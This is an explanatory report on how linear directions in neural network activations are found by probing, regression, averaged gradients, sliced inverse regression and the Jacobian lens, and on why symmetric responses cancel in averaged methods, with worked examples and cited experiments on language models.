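# How reliably a few linear directions explain what a neural network does

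## What it means for a network to depend on a few directions

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. An image enters it as pixel values, and a text enters as a list of numbers for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Each layer then computes new lists, called activations, from the ones before. Llama-2-7B, a small language model that Meta released in 2023, carries 4,096 numbers per token from layer to layer. To explain a network, researchers often look for a few directions in the space of possible activations that account for most of what the network does. Examples include a direction along which true statements differ from false ones and a direction that makes a model refuse a request when its activations move along it.

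Methods for finding these directions include averaged gradients, gradient attributions, linear probes and steering vectors, and they do not always agree. One reason is the shape of the network's response. Most methods find a direction if moving an activation one way along it raises the output and moving it the other way lowers the output. But if the output rises both ways, some methods return zero for that direction, however strong the effect. Much of the theory comes from statisticians, who met this problem when reducing regressions on many variables to a few, and from neuroscientists, who met it when trying to work out which features of an image make a nerve cell fire.

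### Directions, slopes and curvature

An *activation* is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer and one position while processing an input. A *direction* is a vector of length one in the same space. The *projection* of an activation x on a direction v is their dot product, v·x = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + …, a number that measures how far x extends along v. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) scores a text for truthfulness by projecting the activation at its last token on a direction computed from labelled examples.

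A function f of many variables has a partial derivative for each variable, which is the slope of f as that variable changes and the others stay fixed. The *gradient* ∇f(x) is the vector of these slopes. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) shows that the slope of f along a direction is the dot product of the gradient with that direction, and that f increases fastest in the direction of the gradient.

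When the output is a vector, the *Jacobian* is the table whose rows are the gradients of its components. The *Hessian*, H, is the table of second derivatives of a single output. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along xᵢ changes as xⱼ changes. The curvature along v is vᵀHv, which is positive at the bottom of a valley and negative on top of a ridge. All of these are computed at a single point and can differ at other points. For f(x) = x², the slope is 6 at x = 3, −6 at x = −3 and 0 at x = 0, while the curvature is 2 everywhere.

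### The model f(x) = h(Ux)

Suppose that a response f depends on x only through r projections, with r much smaller than the number of dimensions. Stack the r directions as the rows of a matrix U. Then Ux is the list of projections, and

f(x) = h(Ux)

for some function h of r numbers. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, write it this way, and h has the name *link function*. Statisticians call the whole thing a *multi-index model*. Neuroscientists have a close relative of it, in which a few linear filters act on the stimulus and a non-linear function turns the filter outputs into a firing rate.

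Here x can be the network's input and f its output, or x can be an activation at some layer and f whatever the remaining layers compute from it, such as the score of the answer "True" minus the score of "False". The mathematics is the same in both cases, but in a language model the later layers also receive the activations at the other tokens, so f changes from prompt to prompt unless x includes those activations too.

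When f(x) = h(Ux), adding a step w orthogonal to every row of U doesn't change the response, however long the step, because Uw = 0 and so f(x + w) = h(Ux + Uw) = h(Ux) = f(x). Bruna and Hsu (2025) also point out in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* that the gradient at every input is a combination of the rows of U, since the chain rule gives ∇f(x) = Uᵀ∇h(Ux). Every gradient therefore lies in the space spanned by the relevant directions, but sums or averages of gradients may not span all of it.

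Any function can be written as h(Ux) if U contains every direction, so the useful U is the smallest one that works. The *central subspace* is the set of all linear combinations of its rows. The statistical definition instead requires that, given the projections Ux, the rest of x carries no further information about the response. Glaws, Constantine and Cook (2017) proved in *Inverse regression for ridge recovery* that the two conditions are equivalent for a function without noise, such as a network with fixed weights and no random sampling.

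Only the subspace is unique, because rotating the rows of U among themselves and adjusting h to match gives the same f. So when r is greater than one, we cannot tell from the response alone which directions inside the subspace are the "real" ones.

Even the existence of a smallest subspace depends on the inputs. It is enough for them to fill a convex region, meaning a region that contains the straight line between any two of its points. But if every coordinate is either +1 or −1, the single projection x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ + 8x₄ + … takes a different value for every input, so any response can be written as a function h of that one number, though h may be extremely jagged. The same problem arises with a finite set of prompts. In practice, researchers treat the data as a sample from a continuous distribution and look for a reasonably smooth h.

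The exact model is also an idealisation, because real functions tend to vary strongly along some directions and weakly along the rest. Glaws and colleagues warn that weak variation is hard to tell from sampling noise when the sample is limited.

### A line, a square and a product

A function is *odd* if h(−z) = −h(z) and *even* if h(−z) = h(z). Any function is the sum of an even part, [h(z) + h(−z)]/2, and an odd part, [h(z) − h(−z)]/2. This report calls a response "symmetric" if it is even, meaning that it stays the same when the projection changes sign.

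The simplest odd response is a line, h(z) = z. Its slope is the same everywhere, so increasing z by some amount raises the response as much as decreasing z by that amount lowers it.

The square, h(z) = z², is even. Its slope is positive when z > 0, equally negative at the mirror point −z, and zero at z = 0. The response still depends on the projection z, but only on its size.

The graph of the product h(z₁, z₂) = z₁z₂ is a saddle. The effect of z₁ depends on z₂. As z₁ grows, h rises when z₂ = 1, falls at the same rate when z₂ = −1, and stays at zero when z₂ = 0. The product is odd in each variable separately, but it is unchanged when both change sign. This is because z₁z₂ = [(z₁ + z₂)² − (z₁ − z₂)²]/4, a difference of two squares along axes rotated by 45 degrees, and changing both signs leaves each square the same. A product of three variables lacks this joint symmetry, because changing all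 three signs changes the sign of the product.

Language models also show even responses. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) added the vector for a concept to the activations of Google's Gemma3-27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. For pairs of concepts, A and B, it injected the difference A − B in some runs and B − A in others. If detection depended on one projection passing a threshold, at most one of the two could trigger it. Both differences triggered detection in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model detected fairly often on their own, and in 3.2% of 1,000 pairs of concepts that it rarely detected. Because the injected vectors were large and artificial, these percentages do not measure how common even responses are in the model's ordinary operation.

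### Three questions about a direction

People say that a direction "matters" in at least three senses, and a method that is right about one can be wrong about another.

A direction carries information about a property, such as whether a sentence is true or how many objects are in a picture, if an observer can predict the property from the projection of activations onto that direction. Linear probes, which are linear classifiers or regressions trained to predict a property from activations, find such directions. A probe uses only activations and labels, not the rest of the network.

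The question about the central subspace is instead which directions the network's output depends on. Averaged gradients, outer products of gradients and covariance methods from statistics address it using a sample of inputs, while steering, ablation and patching address it by changing an activation and measuring the output. The covariance methods need care because they rely on association. If the response is x₁ and x₆ is a noisy copy of x₁, then x₆ predicts the response well, but changing x₆ alone doesn't change the response.

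Finally, some methods measure which directions matter for a single input. Gradient attributions use slopes to divide an output among the parts of its input. Attribution patching uses one gradient to estimate the effect of replacing an activation with its value on another input. The directions that matter for one input can differ from those that matter in general, and both results can be correct. In the product z₁z₂, changing z₁ has no effect on an input where z₂ is zero and a large effect on an input where z₂ is 5. The size of the step also matters. At the bottom of the valley, the slope is zero, but a step of any nonzero length raises the response.

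Surveys of the field separate these families. For example, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers input attribution, probing and causal verification under separate headings. In everyday use, people still conflate the first two questions, but a fair amount of evidence now indicates that they have different answers.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid. In its final layers, a probe predicted the total count with over 90% accuracy from the activations at positions that held an object, but replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different count did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes predicted the count poorly, yet replacing one object's activation with its counterpart from a two-object image changed the answer from 1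 to 2. They replaced the full activation at a position rather than its component along a single direction, and they tested one small model on 20 pairs of images.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested single directions in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They fitted linear probes for a person's year of birth to the activations of Llama-2-7B. They then replaced the component along the probe's direction in one person's activations with the same component from another person's, and checked whether the decade the model predicted changed to match.

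| How they chose the direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error in the predicted decade after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Least squares with a penalty on large weights | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Trained directly on the effect of the swap | 0.69 | 6.4 |

Both columns are mean squared errors, the first on a scale where the birth year has variance one. The direction with the lowest reading error was useless for steering the network, since its swap error of 13.7 is the same as the error with no swap. Part of its low reading error must be overfitting, because Emneby and colleagues fitted 4,096 weights to 8,000 prompts and measured the error on the same prompts. But they found the same pattern in a toy transformer for which they could list every input sequence up to length eight, so overfitting does not fully explain the result.

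Less extreme cases are common. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for reading truthfulness or sentiment differed from the best direction for steering it in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into interpretable features and compared the 100 with the most weight in the probe to the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. The two sets shared 12 features, and chance would give fewer than one, so the probe was related to the output but was a poor guide to it.

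### The running example

One small function can serve to compare all the methods:

f(x) = x₁ + x₂² + x₃x₄x₅

The function's input has ten coordinates, x₁ to x₁₀, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The function contains a linear term, a squared term and a product. The product has three factors because a product of two could be rewritten as a difference of two squares.

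In the notation above, U has five rows, which pick out the first five coordinates, and h(z) = z₁ + z₂² + z₃z₄z₅. U needs all five rows because the slope of f along a direction w is w₁ + 2w₂x₂ + w₃x₄x₅ + w₄x₃x₅ + w₅x₃x₄, which is zero for every x only if w₁ to w₅ are all zero. So f depends on only five of the ten coordinate directions, and moving along a direction that mixes x₁ with x₆ changes f only through the x₁ part.

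The terms of f share no variables, so their variances add. The linear term contributes 1, and the triple product contributes 1 · 1 · 1 = 1. The square contributes 2, because the fourth power of a standard normal variable has mean 3 and the variance of x₂² is therefore 3 − 1² = 2. The total variance is 4, and half of it comes from the square, which is an even term.

Because the inputs are independent, x₆ to x₁₀ carry no information about f, so the gap between information and dependence seen in the experiments above cannot arise. Anything a method misses here is due to the shape of the response. We apply every method below to this function, and a method succeeds if it recovers the span of the first five coordinates and includes nothing from the other five.

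### Every answer assumes a distribution of inputs

The example depends on the inputs being standard normal as well as on the formula for f. If each input is instead +1 or −1 with equal probability, as in Zhu and colleagues' analysis, then x₂² is always 1, so x₂ no longer affects f and the variance of f drops from 4 to 2.

Whether a response counts as even depends on where the data lie as well as on the network. If x₂ has a mean of 3, we can write it as 3 + u, where u is standard normal. Then x₂² = 9 + 6u + u². The term 6u has variance 36 and the term u² has variance 2, so about 95% of the variation in the square is linear in u. This is because x₂ is now rarely negative, and the square increases with x₂ when x₂ is positive.

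Glaws and colleagues give an example in which changing the input distribution changes the number of relevant directions from one to two. Their function equals (a·x)² when all coordinates of x are positive and (b·x)² otherwise, where the vectors a and b point in different directions. Inputs drawn from the unit cube have only positive coordinates, so the central subspace is the line along a. For normally distributed inputs, it is the plane spanned by a and b.

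Steering vectors in language models show a practical form of the same dependence. Researchers often attribute how well a steering vector works on new text to the dataset that produced it. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found that simple measures of how far apart the two classes of examples lie in that dataset correlate strongly with how well the model can be steered. A list of the directions that matter is therefore incomplete unless it includes the inputs used to compute the average.

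## Methods that average over inputs, and why symmetric effects cancel

The simplest way to find a direction is to take one average over a sample of inputs and use the resulting vector. The four common averages come from different fields and need different data, but when the inputs are normally distributed, they carry almost the same information and all miss symmetric responses.

### Four averages

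The *difference of class means* is the mean activation over one class of inputs, such as true statements, minus the mean activation over another, such as false statements. Researchers compute many steering vectors this way.

*Least-squares regression* fits the linear function a + b·x that minimizes the mean squared error in predicting the response f. Its slope vector is b = Σ⁻¹Cov(x, f), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and Cov(x, f) is the vector of covariances between each input coordinate and the response.

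The *spike-triggered average* comes from neuroscience. An experimenter shows an animal a long series of random stimuli, records when a neuron fires a spike (a brief electrical pulse), and averages the stimuli that came just before the spikes. If the stimuli average to zero overall, a non-zero result shows a pattern the neuron responds to.

The *average gradient*, E[∇f(x)], is the gradient of f averaged over inputs. It requires derivatives, which researchers can compute for an artificial network but can't measure directly in a biological neuron. When f outputs a vector, the average gradient becomes the average Jacobian, which researchers have recently computed for language models.

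### Stein's lemma

The link between these averages is an identity that the statistician Charles Stein published in 1972. For a single standard normal variable z, the density φ(z) has the derivative φ′(z) = −zφ(z). Integration by parts then gives

E[z f(z)] = ∫ z f(z) φ(z) dz = −∫ f(z) φ′(z) dz = ∫ f′(z) φ(z) dz = E[f′(z)].

The boundary term f(z)φ(z) vanishes because φ shrinks faster than any ordinary f grows. For a vector z of independent standard normal variables, the same step applies to each coordinate, so E[z f(z)] = E[∇f(z)].

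For a normal x with mean zero and covariance Σ, write x = Σ^½z and define g(z) = f(Σ^½z). The chain rule gives ∇g(z) = Σ^½∇f(x), and therefore

E[x f(x)] = Σ^½ E[z g(z)] = Σ^½ E[∇g(z)] = Σ E[∇f(x)].

If x has a non-zero mean, x minus its mean replaces x on the left. *Derivative-Free Estimation of the Score Vector and Observed Information Matrix* (2013) states that the lemma requires f to be differentiable and its partial derivatives to have finite mean absolute value. The lemma still holds for piecewise linear networks, because they are continuous at their kinks, but it fails for functions with jumps, such as a hard threshold.

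We can compute the left side from inputs and responses alone, and the right side is the average slope of f. So if the inputs are normally distributed, we can measure the average slope without differentiating f.

### How the four averages line up

If the inputs are normal with mean zero and g is the average gradient, then by Stein's lemma each of the other averages is a multiple of g or of Σg.

| Average | Formula for centred inputs | Value for normal inputs |
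|---|---|---|
| Average gradient | E[∇f] | g |
| Least-squares slope | Σ⁻¹E[x f] | g |
| Spike-triggered average | E[x f] / E[f] | Σg / E[f] |
| Difference of class means | E[x f] / (π(1 − π)) | Σg / (π(1 − π)) |

In the third row, f(x) is the probability that stimulus x causes a spike, and the formula follows from Bayes' rule. In the last row, f(x) is the probability that input x belongs to the first class, and π is the share of inputs in that class. The first class has mean E[x f]/π. The second has mean E[x(1 − f)]/(1 − π), which equals −E[x f]/(1 − π) because E[x] = 0. Subtracting the second mean from the first gives the formula in the table. This derivation doesn't assume normality, so for a yes-or-no label the class-mean difference always equals the regression slope multiplied by Σ and a scalar.

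The two remaining directions, g and Σg, coincide if all coordinates are independent and have the same variance. Otherwise, the angle between them can be large. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances 100 and 1, and the class means differ by 1 in each. The class-mean difference points along (1, 1), while the regression slope points along (0.01, 1), about 44 degrees away. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) describes the directions of its probes for relations such as "above" and "left" as approximately the difference between class means. For a least-squares probe, this description is accurate only when Σ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix.

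Multiplying by Σ can also move the result out of the central subspace. The vector g always lies in that subspace because every gradient does, but Σg generally doesn't, since it includes any irrelevant coordinate that is correlated with a relevant one. Neuroscientists remove the factor Σ by multiplying the spike-triggered average by Σ⁻¹, which turns the average into a regression slope.

### Why symmetric effects cancel

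Suppose the response depends on one projection, f(x) = h(u·x), and h is even. The gradient at x is h′(u·x)u. The derivative of an even function is odd, so the slope at any projection z is the negative of the slope at −z. Normal inputs with mean zero are equally likely to have projection z or −z, so the average gradient is exactly zero. More data doesn't help, because the true average is zero.

The covariance version of the argument is more general because it requires neither smoothness nor normality. If f(−x) = f(x), and x and −x are equally likely, their contributions to the covariance, x f(x) and −x f(x), cancel. For example, suppose an input belongs to the first class when |x₂| > 1, which holds for about 32% of standard normal inputs. The label depends only on x₂, yet both classes have a mean of zero.

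In the running example, the gradient is

∇f(x) = (1, 2x₂, x₄x₅, x₃x₅, x₃x₄, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

The gradient's first entry is always 1. The second has mean zero because x₂ does, and the next three have mean zero because each is a product of two independent variables with mean zero. The average gradient on the five relevant coordinates is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), so averaging loses four of the five directions. Regression finds the same vector. That direction explains a quarter of the variance of f, and in a plot of the response against x₁ the other three quarters look just like noise.

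An odd link can also have an average slope of zero. For h(z) = z³ − 3z, the slope 3z² − 3 is negative between −1 and 1 and positive outside. If z is standard normal, the mean of z² is 1, so the average slope is zero. Evenness is therefore not necessary for the failure, though it is sufficient. The exact condition is Cov(h(z), z) = 0, and whether it holds depends on the spread of the inputs. If z has variance 2, the average slope of h is 3.

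### When regression finds the direction

These averages work well without any knowledge of the link, provided that the link isn't balanced in this way. David Brillinger proved this for regression with normal inputs in 1983, and Ker-Chau Li and Naihua Duan extended it in 1989. So a linear fit still has its slope along the right direction, even if the response is far from linear. *On Stein's Identity and Near-Optimal Estimation in High-dimensional Index Models* (2017) derives the result from Stein's lemma.

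In *Linear regression estimation in non-linear single index models*, Balabdaoui and Thanei (2016) give a proof that doesn't need derivatives. They standardise the inputs and split x into su, where s = u·x, and a remainder w. The two parts are uncorrelated, and for normal variables this makes them independent. So E[w h(s)] = E[w]E[h(s)] = 0, which leaves E[x f(x)] = E[s h(s)]u. In the original coordinates, the slope is u times Cov(h(s), s)/Var(s), so regression finds the direction whenever this covariance isn't zero.

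A link h that only rises, or only falls, always passes the test. If h is increasing and s and s′ are independent draws of the projection, then (h(s) − h(s′))(s − s′) is never negative, and its mean is twice the covariance of h(s) and s. Adding an even function to h leaves this covariance unchanged if the inputs are centred, so a strong symmetric effect doesn't prevent regression from finding a direction that also has a monotone effect. The error in the direction then typically shrinks as 1/√n with n samples, according to *Least squares estimation in the monotone single index model* (2016).

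Li and Duan replaced normality with the weaker *linearity condition*, which requires that, given u·x, the expected value of every other projection of x is a linear function of u·x. All elliptical distributions satisfy it, meaning those whose density is constant on ellipsoids around the mean, such as the normal. Li and Duan also covered any fit that minimises a convex loss, which includes logistic regression. Replacing b·x by its expected value given u·x can't increase the average of a convex loss, and under the linearity condition that expected value is a linear function of u·x, so some best fit lies along u. A similar argument shows that logistic regression also fails on even responses. When x and −x are equally likely, the slopes b and −b have the same average loss. Because the loss is convex, their midpoint, zero, does at least as well as either, so a slope of zero is optimal.

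Prendergast and Garnham (2014), in *Simple response and predictor transformations to adjust for symmetric dependency*, compared an odd and an even link in simulation. They drew ten independent standard normal inputs and set the response to either the sine or the cosine of (x₁ − 2x₂)/2, plus a little noise. With 100 samples, least squares recovered the direction very well for the sine. For the cosine, the squared correlation between the true projection and the least squares estimate averaged 0.220 with 50 samples and 0.210 with 500. With a method based on second moments, it rose from 0.815 to 0.987 between the same two sample sizes.

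The squared correlation of 0.21 exceeds the 0.10 average for a random direction in ten dimensions because of noise, so the excess is not a sign of weak success. For this cosine, the response varies with the projection onto the true direction, which makes the sampling variance of the regression slope about three times as large along that direction as along any other. A random vector with this uneven spread has an average squared correlation close to 0.21.

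### Sliced inverse regression

Regression returns one vector, so it can find at most one direction even when the response depends on several. In 1991 Li proposed *sliced inverse regression*, which can find more. It reverses the roles of input and response and studies how the average input changes as the response changes. After standardising the inputs to mean zero and identity covariance, it has four steps:

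1. Sort the samples by response and cut them into slices, for example ten slices with equal numbers of samples.
2. Average the inputs within each slice.
3. Compute the covariance matrix of these averages, with each slice weighted by its number of samples.
4. Keep the eigenvectors with clearly non-zero eigenvalues.

The slice averages trace a curve through input space as the response rises. If the linearity condition holds, the curve stays inside the central subspace. Aghbalou, Portier and colleagues give a short proof in *Tail Inverse Regression* (2021). Let P be the projection onto the central subspace. Given Px, the response contains no further information about x, and under the linearity condition, the expected value of x given Px is Px. Averaging over the inputs with response y then gives E[x | y] = P E[x | y], which lies in the subspace.

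With two slices, the method reduces to a difference of class means. With many slices, it is equivalent to trying every transformation of the response at once, because regressing a transformed response t(f) on standardised inputs gives the slope E[x t(f)], a weighted combination of the slice averages. So the method succeeds on z³ − 3z, because the response is above 2 only when z is above 2, which gives the top slices a positive average.

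Sliced inverse regression fails when the response is even, because x and −x have the same response and fall into the same slice, which makes every slice average zero. Glaws and colleagues demonstrate this with f = x₁x₂ and normal inputs, where the method finds no directions although the response depends on both inputs. They add that shifting the function to (x₁ + c₁)(x₂ + c₂), with both constants non-zero, breaks the symmetry and lets the method recover the whole plane. This also requires c₁ and c₂ to differ in absolute value. If they are equal, exchanging x₁ and x₂ leaves the response unchanged, so the two coordinates have the same average in every slice and the method finds only the diagonal.

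In the running example, sliced inverse regression does no better than the average gradient. Changing the sign of x₂ leaves f unchanged, and so does changing the signs of any two of x₃, x₄ and x₅ together. Each of these four coordinates therefore has mean zero given any value of the response, so the method can find only the x₁ direction. The same argument applies to the difference of class means if we label inputs by whether f exceeds any fixed threshold.

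### A nearly symmetric response

Exact symmetry is rare in a trained network, so a more realistic example is f(x) = (x + 0.1)², with x standard normal. This expands to x² + 0.2x + 0.01. The slope is 2x + 0.2, so the average slope is 0.2, while a typical slope has a magnitude of about 2. The linear term accounts for only about 2% of the variance of f.

The average is no longer zero, so we can detect it with enough data. If we can read the gradient, each sample gives one value of 2x + 0.2, with a standard deviation of 2. The mean of n samples has a standard error of 2/√n. For the average of 0.2 to be three standard errors from zero, we need √n = 30, or 900 samples.

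With labelled data alone, we use Stein's lemma and average x times the response, after subtracting the response's mean. Each sample contributes

x(f − E[f]) = x³ − x + 0.2x².

The mean is again 0.2. The term x³ − x has variance 15 − 6 + 1 = 10, from the sixth, fourth and second moments of a normal variable, and 0.2x² adds 0.08. So n must be 9 × 10.08/0.04, or about 2,300 samples. If we don't centre the response, the variance rises to about 15 and the number of samples needed to about 3,400.

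For (x + a)² with small a, a method that averages gradients needs about 9/a² samples, and one that uses labelled data needs about 22/a². At a = 0.01, these are 90,000 and roughly 225,000 samples.

These figures are for testing whether one known coordinate differs from zero. Finding the direction among many coordinates takes more labelled data, because every irrelevant coordinate adds noise. With ten independent inputs and 2,300 samples, the noise from the other nine tilts the estimate by about 24 degrees. With 4,096 inputs, as in the activations of Llama-2-7B, and the same number of samples, the noise would be nearly ten times the signal. Reducing it to the size of the signal would take about 210,000 samples.

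Individual gradients don't have this problem when f depends on a single direction u. Every non-zero gradient is then a multiple of u, so one is enough to find it. Averaging signed gradients cancels this information.

Paninski's *Convergence properties of three spike-triggered analysis techniques* (2003) derived the corresponding formula for neurons. For normally distributed stimuli in d dimensions with standard deviation σ, the typical angle between the spike-triggered average and the true direction is about σ√(d − 1)/(m√N) after N spikes. The quantity m is the mean projection onto the true direction of the stimuli that trigger spikes, and it measures how asymmetric the response is. With 100 dimensions, getting within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) takes roughly 9,900 spikes if m equals σ, and 990,000 if m is a tenth of σ. Paninski's example of a small m is the complex cell of the visual cortex,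 which responds about equally to a pattern and its negative.

### Inputs that are not elliptical

Whether the regression slope and the average gradient point the same way depends on the input distribution as well as the response. The function f(x) = (x₁ + 2x₂)³ is strictly increasing along (1, 2), so nothing cancels. For independent standard normal inputs, the regression slope is (15, 30), exactly along (1, 2). If the inputs are instead uniform with the same mean and variance, their fourth moment falls from 3 to 1.8 and the slope becomes (13.8, 20.4), which is about 7.5 degrees off however many samples we collect. The average gradient is (15, 30) in both cases.

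The bias can be much worse when one input depends on another non-linearly. Let x₁ be standard normal, let x₂ = x₁² − 1 plus independent standard normal noise, and let f = x₁². Although f depends only on x₁, it is correlated with x₂ and not with x₁, so the regression slope is (0, 2/3). The fit explains two thirds of the variance, but its direction is at right angles to the correct one. Sliced inverse regression returns the same wrong direction. The average gradient is zero, so it misses x₁ but doesn't falsely indicate x₂. The linearity condition fails here because the expected value of x₂ given x₁ is x₁² − 1, which is not linear in x₁.

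A stimulus distribution is radially symmetric if every rotation leaves it unchanged. Paninski proved that for every distribution without this symmetry, the spike-triggered average is biased for at least one possible response, even with infinite data. He notes that natural images and sounds typically lack this symmetry.

How much this matters in high dimensions is less clear. Prendergast and Garnham cite a 1993 result of Peter Hall and Li that the linearity condition often holds approximately when there are many inputs, because most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data look roughly normal. That is reassuring for a direction picked at random, but a network's directions come from training, and researchers look for directions such as those along which activations form two clusters, where the projection isn't normal.

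Stein's lemma extends to non-normal distributions. *Multi-Source Transfer Learning of Sparse Single-Index Models* (2026) replaces x with the *score* s(x) = −∇ log p(x), where p is the density of the inputs, and obtains E[f(x)s(x)] = E[∇f(x)] for densities that fall off fast enough. For centred normal inputs the score is Σ⁻¹x, which gives back ordinary regression. Using the score removes the bias but requires estimating it, possibly in thousands of dimensions. Responses that are even functions of x still cancel, because the result is still the average gradient.

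In language models, regression slopes and average gradients can differ greatly. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared the two in GPT-2, two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, using directions from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct an activation as a combination of a few features out of thousands. For each direction, they regressed the log-probability of the model's answer on the activation's projection onto it, and computed the average gradient along it. The median ratio of the average gradient to the regression slope, ignoring signs, was between 2.8% and 4.6% across the four models.

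Guo and colleagues split the gap exactly into parts. The *Stein residual* is the amount by which Stein's lemma fails, Cov(x, f) − ΣE[∇f], measured along the relevant direction. It is zero when activations are normally distributed, but its median size was 58% to 92% of the regression coefficient. A second part, 41% to 59%, arises because a regression on one projection also includes the effects of everything correlated with that projection. The two parts can have opposite signs, so their sizes needn't add up to the gap.

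Guo and colleagues computed these quantities within groups of three to eleven similar prompts, so the gap could differ over a large body of text. They report that checks for sampling noise supported the same qualitative conclusion. The average gradient also predicted the effect of small steering steps almost perfectly, with a median ratio of 1.00. But they measured that effect as the difference between a step forward and an equal step back, which also cancels any even response.

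## Averaged Jacobians in language models

A language model outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary, and researchers use average Jacobians to find which tokens an intermediate activation pushes the model towards. Opposite slopes cancel in these averages too, but here the researchers partly want them to.

An early use was fact recall. In 2023 Hernandez and colleagues approximated relations such as "plays the instrument" by linear maps from the model's representation of a subject to its representation of the object. Given the representation of Miles Davis, the map for this relation produces "trumpet". Near an example subject s₀, the first-order approximation of the model's computation F is

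F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s₀)(s − s₀),

and averaging it over several examples gives one matrix and one constant vector. Because all the examples involve the same relation, the average keeps what the model does to any subject when it recalls an instrument.

### How the Jacobian lens works

In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied the idea to the whole vocabulary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the *Jacobian lens*, which turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to output.

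A transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, keeps one vector for each token position, and each layer adds to that vector. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix* W_U, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. This gives the scores for the next token. Computing and using the lens takes four steps:

1. Choose a layer ℓ and a position t, and compute the Jacobian of the final-layer activation at position t′ with respect to the activation at layer ℓ and position t. Position t′ can be t itself or any later one, because the model draws on earlier tokens when it processes later ones.
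2. Average these Jacobians over all such pairs of positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. The result is one square matrix per layer, J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t].
3. To read an activation h, compute J_ℓh, rescale it as the model rescales its final activation, and multiply by W_U.
4. Sort the tokens by score and look at the top few.

The lens also assigns each token a direction, which is the token's row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ. If w is the token's row of W_U, its lens direction is wJ_ℓ = E[w ∂h_final/∂h]. Apart from the rescaling, this is the average gradient of the token's score, w·h_final. So each lens direction is an average gradient of the kind discussed in the previous section, with the token's score as the response function.

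Two older methods serve as comparisons. The *logit lens* multiplies an intermediate activation by W_U directly, as if J_ℓ were the identity matrix. The *tuned lens* trains a linear map and an offset for each layer so that the result matches the model's final prediction.

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so the lens directions together can span the whole space, rather than a small subspace as in the model f(x) = h(Ux). Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* as the set of activations that are sums of a few lens directions with non-negative weights, typically using at most 25 directions. They found that the part of an activation in the J-space accounts for at most 10% of its variance. Barez and colleagues instead use "J-space" for the range of layers in which the lens works best.

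Step 3 takes a matrix that describes the effects of small changes and applies it to a whole activation. The running example shows how this can rank tokens wrongly. Suppose its three terms are the scores of three tokens, A = x₁, B = x₂² and C = x₃x₄x₅. With standard normal inputs, the average Jacobian has the row (1, 0, 0, …) for A and rows of zeros for B and C. At an input with x₁ = 0.1, x₂ = 3 and x₃ = x₄ = x₅ = 2, the true scores are 0.1, 9 and 8, but the lens gives 0.1, 0 and 0, so it ranks A first even though A has the lowest true score.

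### What the average discards

Real activations are rarely so symmetric, but a direction's effect often depends on context. A direction that represents "hot" probably makes the word "hot" more likely in most texts but less likely after "The opposite of hot is". The table compares four directions by their effect on one output.

| Effect of a small step along the direction | Average effect | Mean squared effect |
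|---|---|---|
| +0.2 in every context | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| +1 in 20% of contexts, 0 in the rest | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| +1 in 60% of contexts, −1 in 40% | 0.2 | 1 |
| +1 in half of contexts, −1 in the other half | 0 | 1 |

An averaged Jacobian treats the first three as equal and misses the fourth. Averages of squared gradients, covered in a later section, distinguish the first three but lose the sign.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, express the loss as a comparison between contexts. They split the Jacobian in each context c into a part that all contexts share and a context-specific part, R_c. After averaging, the context-specific response to a direction v has the squared length

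‖E[R_c]v‖² = E[(R_c v)·(R_c′ v)],

where c and c′ are two contexts drawn independently. This holds because the squared length of an average is the dot product of the average with itself. The right-hand side is large if two random contexts respond alike to v, and zero if their responses are unrelated.

The same identity applies to the 60/40 direction in the table. The responses in two random contexts have the same sign with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 and opposite signs with probability 0.48. Their expected product is 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04, which is 0.2², the square of the average effect. The mean squared effect is 1 because each context's response is multiplied by itself.

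Ostrow and colleagues then write the length of the lens's response to v as a product of three factors:

- The *magnitude* is the average size of the response, over contexts and over later token positions.
- The *lag coherence* is the share of that size that remains after averaging over later positions within each context. It is near zero if the response changes sign from one token to the next.
- The *context coherence* is the share of what is left that remains after averaging over contexts. For the 60/40 direction it is 0.2.

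The averaged matrix most amplifies the directions for which the product of the three factors is largest. A topic that persists through a document can score high on all three, while grammatical information that changes with every word has low lag coherence. None of the factors measures how much activations vary along v, so v can dominate the average Jacobian and still account for almost none of the variance. This is consistent with the J-space's small share of the variance.

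Their test of context coherence contains a case much like the product z₁z₂. They trained a two-layer transformer to predict sequences generated from hidden two-valued states. A visible key, +1 or −1, indicated whether the displayed state was the true one or its opposite. To predict well, the network has to multiply the displayed state by the key. The displayed state's effect therefore has the sign of the key, and the average effect is proportional to the key's mean. When +1 and −1 are equally common, the averaged Jacobian for the displayed state is zero, even though an ideal predictor relies on that state whenever it appears.

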